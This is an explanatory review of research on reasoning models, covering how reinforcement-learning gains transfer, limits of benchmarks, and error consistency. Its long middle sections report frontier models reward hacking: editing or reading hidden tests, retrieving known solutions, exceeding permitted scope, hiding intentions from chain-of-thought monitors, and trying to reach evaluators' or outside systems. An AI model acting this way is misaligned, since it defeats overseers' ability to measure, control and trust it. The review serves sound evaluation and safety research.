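Two copies of the model, one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other by imitation, gained similar amounts on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. But reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 10.9 points, while imitation lowered it by 7.8 points and badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions.

The transferability index exaggerates how much carried over. The copy trained with reinforcement learning had an index of 79.6 for other reasoning, mostly because of ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on ACPBench, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. CoQA similarly inflates the non-reasoning index, which would fall from 29.3 to about 5 without it. The index can also be high because a model learned little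 mathematics. A third copy, which imitated solutions written without long thinking, gained only 4.6 points in mathematics and had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning.

The contrast between the two methods also appears in average scores, not just in the index. On the three reasoning tests other than ACPBench, the average score rose from 36.6% to 46.2% with reinforcement learning but only to 37.5% with imitation.

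### Learning from one's own outputs

Huan and colleagues argue that this is because reinforcement learning changes the model less than imitation does. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs (on-policy training), so each update strengthens text it was already fairly likely to write. Imitation is off-policy because the model trains on text that another model wrote. It learns the other model's habits along with its mathematics, and may carry those habits into unrelated tasks.

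One of their prompts asked for a resignation email. The researchers counted the tokens in each response that the base model would have ranked differently at the same point. The model trained with reinforcement learning produced 14 such tokens. The imitating model produced 158, including several repetitions of "Wait", which may be useful in a long derivation but is pointless in an email. On IFEval's instructions, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitating the solutions without long thinking.

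The ICML 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds experiments that separate the two factors. On-policy training improved transfer with either rewards or supervised learning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) cites other controlled experiments as evidence that on-policy sampling is an important reason why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting.

This explains why reinforcement learning does less damage, but it explains less well why training on mathematics should improve programming. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning kept a more balanced set of skills than one trained by imitation, but that its absolute gains outside mathematics were limited. Imitation's weak transfer may also depend on the length of training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced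 it with a short training run, but got a different result with a longer one.

### Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used Huan's mathematics problems to train two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but didn't produce gains on every task. Whether a gain carries over therefore depends on the starting model as well as the training method.

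Cheng and colleagues explain this by treating a chain of thought as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Let M be the strategies that would solve a new problem, and S the strategies that training on related problems supports most. In their idealised model, if training runs to its limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

$$P_{\text{after}}(M)=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(S\cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

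Suppose a base model chooses among three strategies with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Training rewards the first two equally and, at its limit, eliminates the third. If only the second strategy solves a new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only the third does, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one subject and harm another. Real training stops well before this limit, so the third strategy's probability should fall without reaching zero.

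Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts by comparing 16 outputs from each version of Qwen on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. But 12.7% of the trained model's outputs used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 outputs for the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base outputs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's outputs used binary search, which is much faster. The trained model made this change even though its training problems were all mathematical. The base model may still have been able to use binary search, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 outputs.

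They also found a clear gain outside mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1 fell on the same puzzle.

### From checkable answers to conversation

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer, so a verifier can't grade the responses. Developers usually train for these tasks with a learned reward model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B-Base, using 5,000 prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm in every run.

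| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA-Diamond | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 65.8% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points but did not improve the score on graduate-level science. It also more than doubled the score on Arena-Hard, a conversation test that measures how often a model wins against an early version of GPT-4, as judged by another language model. But chat training achieved a much higher Arena-Hard score, and the gap was wider on a second conversation test, AlpacaEval 2, where mathematics training scored 29.9% and chat training 61.2%. A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward the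 model for making the rest of the response clear or helpful.

More surprisingly, transfer also occurred in the opposite direction. Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though it never used a correct answer. The model may have learned something general from both kinds of training, or both may have brought out abilities it already had. Just 1,000 prompts produced most of the gain in mathematics and code, which favours the second explanation. Yin and colleagues argue that the models reasoned better, because reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start. This rules out better formatting as the main cause, but bringing out existing abilities would also reduce reasoning errors.

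The comparison on conversation somewhat favours the models trained with a reward model, because they were trained to score well with one automatic judge and then graded by another. They also wrote longer responses. When Yin and colleagues used a version of the score that discounts length and formatting, chat training still scored 77.0%, against 62.8% for training on mathematics with a verifier.

### Training on hundreds of kinds of problem

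If gains from training on mathematics transfer only partly, developers can train on more kinds of problem. For *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 300 environments, each a small program that generates problems, computes the answers and checks the model's response. Their method, RACES, joins environments whose inputs and outputs match. For example, one environment might reverse a list of numbers, and the next might add up every second number in the reversed list.

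The researchers turned these chains into several kinds of problem. In one, the model carries out the steps in order and reports every intermediate result. In another, it is given the starting value, the final value and a shuffled list of steps, and must work out their order. A third adds steps that don't belong.

They trained two models that could already reason at length and tested them on programming, puzzles, long documents, instruction-following and competition mathematics. They hadn't used any of these tests to build the environments.

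| Average test score | Distilled R1, 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.2 | 58.8 |
| 300 environments, used separately | 48.8 | 60.1 |
| The same environments, joined | 51.3 | 61.1 |

The gains extended to tasks quite unlike short programs. The distilled model improved from 70.6 to 74.6 on instruction-following and from 32.5 to 36.0 on long documents. The number of environments had a smaller effect than one might expect. Training on all 300 environments separately added only 0.6 points for one model and 1.3 for the other, and joining just 50 worked about as well.

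The sceptics' argument matters less in practice when a model is trained broadly. A model that can only recombine familiar solutions is of little use in law if it was trained only on mathematics. If it was trained on hundreds of kinds of task, including legal ones, many more requests will resemble its training tasks, which helps users whether or not the model has learned a general method.

But broad training makes generalisation harder to test, because almost any new benchmark may resemble part of the training data. Xiang and colleagues can compare their tests with a known list of 300 training environments, but outsiders have no such list for a closed frontier model. They therefore can't easily tell whether the model has learned a general method or has practised a very wide range of tasks.

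### Scores that rise together

For frontier models, the best public evidence of broad gains comes from comparing many models on many benchmarks. The scores tend to rise together, so a model that beats another at mathematics usually also beats it at science and programming. This lets Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, summarise a model's results as a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on it in September 2024, and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025.

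Models' scores would not rise together like this if training for mathematics usually made them worse at everything else. But a common factor across models doesn't show that practice in one subject improves another. A developer with more computing power and better data can make a model better at both mathematics and law, even if training in one doesn't help with the other. An index also covers only what benchmarks measure, and benchmarks are easiest to build for tasks with checkable answers.

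The best score on the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so public reasoning models can't have caused the first part of the acceleration. But that date is an estimate, and the best score jumps when new models come out, so the acceleration may have started later. The length of task that models can complete, a separate measure, began growing faster in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and calls it "seemingly driven by reasoning models".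 But one of the three combines only mathematics benchmarks, so it can't show faster progress in other subjects.

Epoch AI also finds that since September 2024 the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year, and the best score among non-reasoning models by 6. This comparison is better evidence than the timing alone, but developers increasingly put their best data and largest budgets into reasoning models, and non-reasoning models might have improved faster with the same investment. A cleaner test would be to train one model with and without the reasoning stage, using equal resources, and compare the two versions on all the benchmarks.

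### Code that passes and code that people accept

Even broad gains on benchmarks may not carry over to real work, where people judge results by more than a test can check. Two 2026 studies tested models on software changes and on long professional tasks. Neither study's headline figures compare the same model with thinking on and off, so they describe language models in general and do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

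*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

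After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, approval rates were 24 points lower than test scores. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't measure.

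METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of acceptable work, since they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and differed in far more than their reasoning, so the study can't show whether reasoning widened the gap.

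### Long professional tasks

GDPx tests long professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx* that the best model at the benchmark's launch on 2 November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12%. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, one finance task requires the model to search about 2,000 files for the facts behind the purchase of a snack company.

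Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the benchmark belongs to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells subscriptions to its analysis, and that the tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These start-ups benefit if a prominent test exposes weaknesses that their data could help fix. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason for independent checks of the tasks and the grading.

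The 12% also doesn't measure how much professional work models can do, because SemiAnalysis set out to make tasks that the best models would usually fail. The finance and law tasks use all-or-nothing grading by default, so a model that meets each of 30 requirements 90% of the time passes only 4% of the time. Some models also lost points because their safety filters blocked tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

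Scores rose quickly after the launch. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. These rankings don't isolate reasoning either, because they compare different models, which ran in their own companies' harnesses where possible.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), an earlier test based on the work of experienced professionals, did vary the amount of reasoning, and found that more reasoning effort improved performance. This is direct evidence that the benefit extends beyond mathematics and code. More context and a better harness also helped. But according to Under30CEO, SemiAnalysis objects that every GDPval prompt contains all the details the model needs, while people at work often have to find them first. The result therefore shows that more reasoning helps a model complete well-specified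 professional tasks, but not how much it helps when the model must first find out what the task requires.

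## Do reasoning models exploit the scorer?

When a program grades a long task, a model may find a way to pass the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, specification gaming or cheating. These terms mean that the model earned its score by a route the task's designer ruled out or never intended, not necessarily that it intended to deceive anyone. The behaviour is close to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. In 2026, it became common enough to stop METR from getting a reliable result for a leading model.

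### One set of runs, three results

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates the horizon from the model's success rate on more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The tasks are well specified, and a program can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in that time than to a day's work by an experienced employee.

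In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating runs.

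| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

To see how the same runs can give such different results, suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are excluded (three of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Judging by this task alone, its time horizon could be below, at or above 16 hours, depending on how cheating is counted.

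Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without the shortcut, and counting it as success assumes that the model would have succeeded anyway. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the honest ones, which is unlikely if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest comes from extending the curve far beyond the range of METR's tasks. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval for that figure extends to more than five years of full-time work. The lowest figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating run it missed counts as a success. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

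METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. That makes 270 hours implausible as a measure of its ability. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating is easier to identify if no honest solution can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the correct result for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks have two tests that require different results for the same input. The researchers told the models to follow the description and not to change the tests, so a model can pass only by breaking these instructions.

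They made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark from the previous section. GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory versions, and o3 passed 49%. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running. Cheating was much rarer on 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the versions with one wrong test.

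Zhong and colleagues measured these rates using instructions they had already refined to discourage cheating. With looser instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The loosest instructions asked for a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which is impossible, so "cheating" is a slightly harsh word for that result. But the rate was also above 85% when the instructions said only to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The strictest instructions, which told the models to stop and report a faulty test, lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

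It isn't always obvious what a model should do when the description and the tests disagree. Real projects have mistakes in both, and a programmer might reasonably trust the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found much higher rates of reward hacking on ambiguous problems and calls the desirable behaviour in such cases debatable. We therefore can't infer from high rates on impossible tasks how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists.

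### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Models also cheat on solvable tasks, especially difficult ones. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* reports exploits on realistic problems that required models to make software run faster. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs at one hard programming task. Many attempts to cheat fail or get caught, so the effect on scores is smaller. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a campaign newsletter, says 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating.

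The share can be much higher on public benchmarks, whose solutions may be available online. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a check by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An AI reviewer examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder software-repair benchmark, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The model might have solved some of those tasks anyway, but the benchmark score can't show how many.

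*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time in cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, and AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

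Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero cites another benchmark, SpecBench, on which more capable models cheated less. The developer's training choices probably matter more than capability alone, which is also AISI's interpretation.

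### Do models recognise that they are cheating?

If models cheat because they misunderstand the task, a clear instruction should stop them. METR tested this in a 2025 report mainly about o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Rogero reproduces the results for five versions of a prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
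| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the additions made cheating rare. The percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the differences between prompts could easily be chance. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, found cheating in all ten of o3's runs on a similar task. Clarifying the instructions again didn't help, but adding what its author calls a more situational instruction reduced cheating to three runs in ten.

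A model that ignores an instruction may not recognise its own behaviour as cheating. When AISI asked models about their actions afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was permitted, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, the model considered in its chain of thought whether an action would be cheating, and then went ahead.

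Models often describe the shortcut in their chain of thought as a sensible choice. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on long data-processing and programming tasks that had honest solutions. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of the exploits came with an explicit rationale, typically that the shortcut was faster or more practical. The other 28% had no such explanation, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss them. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training a model's chain of thought against a monitor can lead the model to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

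### Is reasoning responsible?

The evidence so far comes from comparing models that differ in much more than their reasoning. A better comparison tests the same model before and after reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes this comparison for four pairs of models on eight tests. In one test, a customer-service model can avoid bad ratings by withholding the feedback link from unhappy customers. In another, a model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

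The trained model cheated more often in all four pairs, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. For example, a 32% increase would raise the cheating rate from 25% of runs to 33%. DeepSeek-R1 cheated 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it came from. The smallest increase was for OLMo-3-32B, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate other reasoning models' chains of thought. The other three pairs started from ordinary models, so their increases combine the effects of reinforcement learning and of learning to reason at length.

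Thaman found a much larger gap, with DeepSeek-V3 cheating in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. R1-Zero learned through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. The two models share a base model but differ in all their later training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated sample. Each family of tasks has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%, but the paper reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in the four families. The direction of the difference agrees with the other study, but its size needs an independent check.

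Giving a trained model more time to think makes less difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Every model cheated more at high effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped, and every model had at least one test on which more effort reduced cheating. Two Claude models could also be run with no reasoning, and they cheated most, or tied for most, in that setting.

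So training seems to affect exploitation more than the chain of thought a model writes for a particular task does. Researchers can isolate the gain from reasoning by comparing a base model with its trained version, or the same model with thinking on and off. On a coding test with weak checks, exploits are therefore more likely to inflate the first difference than the second. However, the clean evidence from switching thinking on and off comes from only two models, both from 2025.

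Models can exploit a proxy without reasoning. Rogero describes an older image classifier meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It learned to recognise which hospital had taken each scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### Finding a shortcut and choosing to use it

A trained model might cheat more because it has become better at finding shortcuts or because it is more inclined to use them. Its cheating rate is the product of the two:

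$$P(\text{cheats}) = P(\text{finds a shortcut}) \times P(\text{uses it}\mid\text{finds it})$$

Suppose a model finds a shortcut in 20% of runs and uses it in half of those, so that it cheats in 10% of runs. Training could double the rate of cheating if the model came to find the shortcut in 40% of runs, or if it came to use the shortcut every time it found one. The first change would be a side effect of greater competence, while the second would be a stronger tendency to use shortcuts.

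Greater ability clearly explains some of the increase. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw that models without reasoning training struggled to make progress on the more complicated tasks, and a model that can't get started has no opportunity to cheat. The relative increase after training also averaged 301% on the three coding tests, compared with 43% on the five others.

But the five other tests require little skill to exploit. One of them even tells the model which wrong answer the grader will reward. More exploitation on tests like these suggests that the models also became more inclined to exploit the grader. Rogero describes more direct evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grader would reward, then tested them on cases where the two conflicted.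 The models strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as o3's training progressed.

High ability doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed similar shares of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but on the standard versions Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases. Opus 4.5 can also reason at length, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably make it cheat often.

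Models seem to cheat more when the shortcut is easy compared with the honest solution. Thaman made versions of the tasks that were harder to solve honestly but had the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and cheating increased in all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Opus 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be convincing by itself. ImpossibleBench showed the opposite pattern, with more cheating on tasks that had originally been easy. The two results are compatible because no honest solution could pass in ImpossibleBench at any level of difficulty, so a harder task only made the exploit more difficult.

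A rising share of passes on difficult tasks may come from exploits, so a higher pass rate on those tasks doesn't necessarily show that reasoning gains extend to harder work.

### When the habit spreads

Cheating can generalise further than the skills that models learn through reinforcement learning, which often weaken as problems become less like the training problems. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. According to Rogero, other unwanted behaviour increased drastically, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a test based only on chat would have missed it.

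*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate set of training runs. Misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers want) rose clearly when models began to reward hack, while models that never learned to do so showed no such rise. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the problem, and reward hacking itself seems to have contributed.

How the model interprets the cheating may also matter. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Training on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour gave the model that belief but did not protect it from misalignment in the same way. Rogero notes that researchers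 don't fully understand why inoculation prompting works and have already found gaps in it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues may have found a milder form of the same spread. The models they tested had trained largely on mathematics and code, though some had also trained on a wider range of tasks, and they cheated more in sales and customer service too. The results don't show whether the models had learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over, or whether long reasoning by itself made them pay more attention to how they would be scored.

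### How much better tests and instructions help

Much of this cheating depends on weaknesses that the people running the tests can fix.

| Change | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contradictory LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, contradictory SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
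| Option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for human help | o3, contradictory SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| Repaired environment | Average of Thaman's 13 models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

Instructions made much less difference on large software projects than on short problems. Letting the model stop worked better there, at least for OpenAI's models, but Claude Opus 4.1 responded much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also told models not to use the particular exploit that each test measured. Cheating fell almost to zero on the sales task but only slightly on the coding tasks. The researchers point out that developers can't write such specific warnings for real work because they usually don't know every exploit in advance.

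Hiding the tests brought cheating on ImpossibleBench close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop and stopped models from editing them, though other exploits remained possible. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised honest performance on SWE-bench from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory version from 33% to 38%.

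Thaman's repairs included stricter checks at each step and less access to files the task didn't require. The share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If many of the correct answers had depended on shortcuts, the repairs should have lowered that figure noticeably, so the models in these tests often cheated on work they could do honestly. The same may be true of some of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, in which case METR's usual rule would understate its ability. But METR's longest tasks are much harder than Thaman's, and only rerunning Sol on repaired versions would show how many it could solve.

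Repairs can also lead a capable model to look for another exploit. Rogero describes coding agents that tried other commands with the same effect when one was blocked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test. In a less serious case, AISI accidentally made a test impossible to solve, and the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

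## Does longer thinking make models more consistent?

A model that never cheats can still be unreliable, because it may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. Consistency here means both that repeated runs of the same task agree and that, in a single long run, the model pursues the same goal until the task is finished. Fluent writing isn't evidence of either, since ten chains of thought can read smoothly and reach different answers.

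### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured agreement between runs with a standard decomposition from statistics:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time. At 1, its answers are right on average and all its error comes from variance.

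For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests each run passed. If a test passes in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. Over a whole benchmark, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that a test which failed in one run would pass in another. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each option, mainly using KL divergence. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

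They took at least 30 samples per question. On the multiple-choice exams, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and ran each three times, so the variance reflects sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance in sampling. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and a set of questions about safety-related attitudes, such as how the model would feel about being switched off. The work dates from summer 2025.

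### Long runs and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues first sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. The model's errors were more inconsistent on questions it reasoned about for longer, and on software tasks where it took more actions. These questions and tasks were also harder, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. But lower accuracy doesn't automatically make errors more inconsistent, because for a single unit test a lower pass rate means a lower error-incoherence.

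To hold difficulty fixed, they then split the runs on each question at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was similar in the two halves. This can happen if the wrong answers become more varied. Suppose half the runs on a four-option question are correct. Measured by squared distance, error-incoherence is 50% if the other runs all choose the same wrong option and 67% if they spread evenly over the three wrong options.

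When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget therefore seems to make answers a little more consistent, even though runs that are unusually long for their question tend to be less consistent. These findings are compatible if models write more because they are stuck, and the length itself does not cause the inconsistency. Discarding the long runs would make the remaining answers agree more, but would not make them noticeably more accurate.

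Combining several runs had a much larger effect than raising the budget. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging over E runs divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts.

### A ratio that rises while both parts shrink

Error-incoherence describes what a model's errors consist of, not how large they are. It can therefore go up even when a model improves in every respect, as in the following made-up example.

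| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Newer model | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 67% |
| Newer model, average of eight runs | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% |

The newer model has both lower bias and lower variance than the older one. Its ratio is higher only because bias fell faster than variance. Averaging eight runs also removes a larger share of its error, cutting the total from 0.12 to 0.05, whereas the older model's would fall only from 0.40 to about 0.31.

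Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and their errors fell fastest on the hardest questions. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. It rose because bias fell faster than variance. Results were similar on GPQA and for Google's Gemma 3 models, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

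### The dispute over the word "coherence"

The paper concludes that advanced AI is likely to fail in inconsistent ways that don't reflect any stable goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the paper's original version switched between its technical measure of "incoherence" and the everyday meaning of the word. By the technical measure, a nearly perfect model could be highly incoherent if its few tiny errors were random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed level or improved with model size in most of the experiments, and that none of the results justified predictions about superintelligent systems. He accepts that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence increases with task length.

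One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". This author also named two kinds of coherence that the paper did not study, which are how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single run are related. A second author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the paper but defended the paper itself. He called the relationship with task length "extremely robust" and the one with model size complex. The current versions of the paper and the blog post use the term "error-incoherence".

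On model size, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of three settings. But one of the two is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence. The other used toy networks of at most 5 million parameters, trained to imitate an optimisation algorithm. The only setting that used real language models gave mixed results, which favours RobertM on this point.

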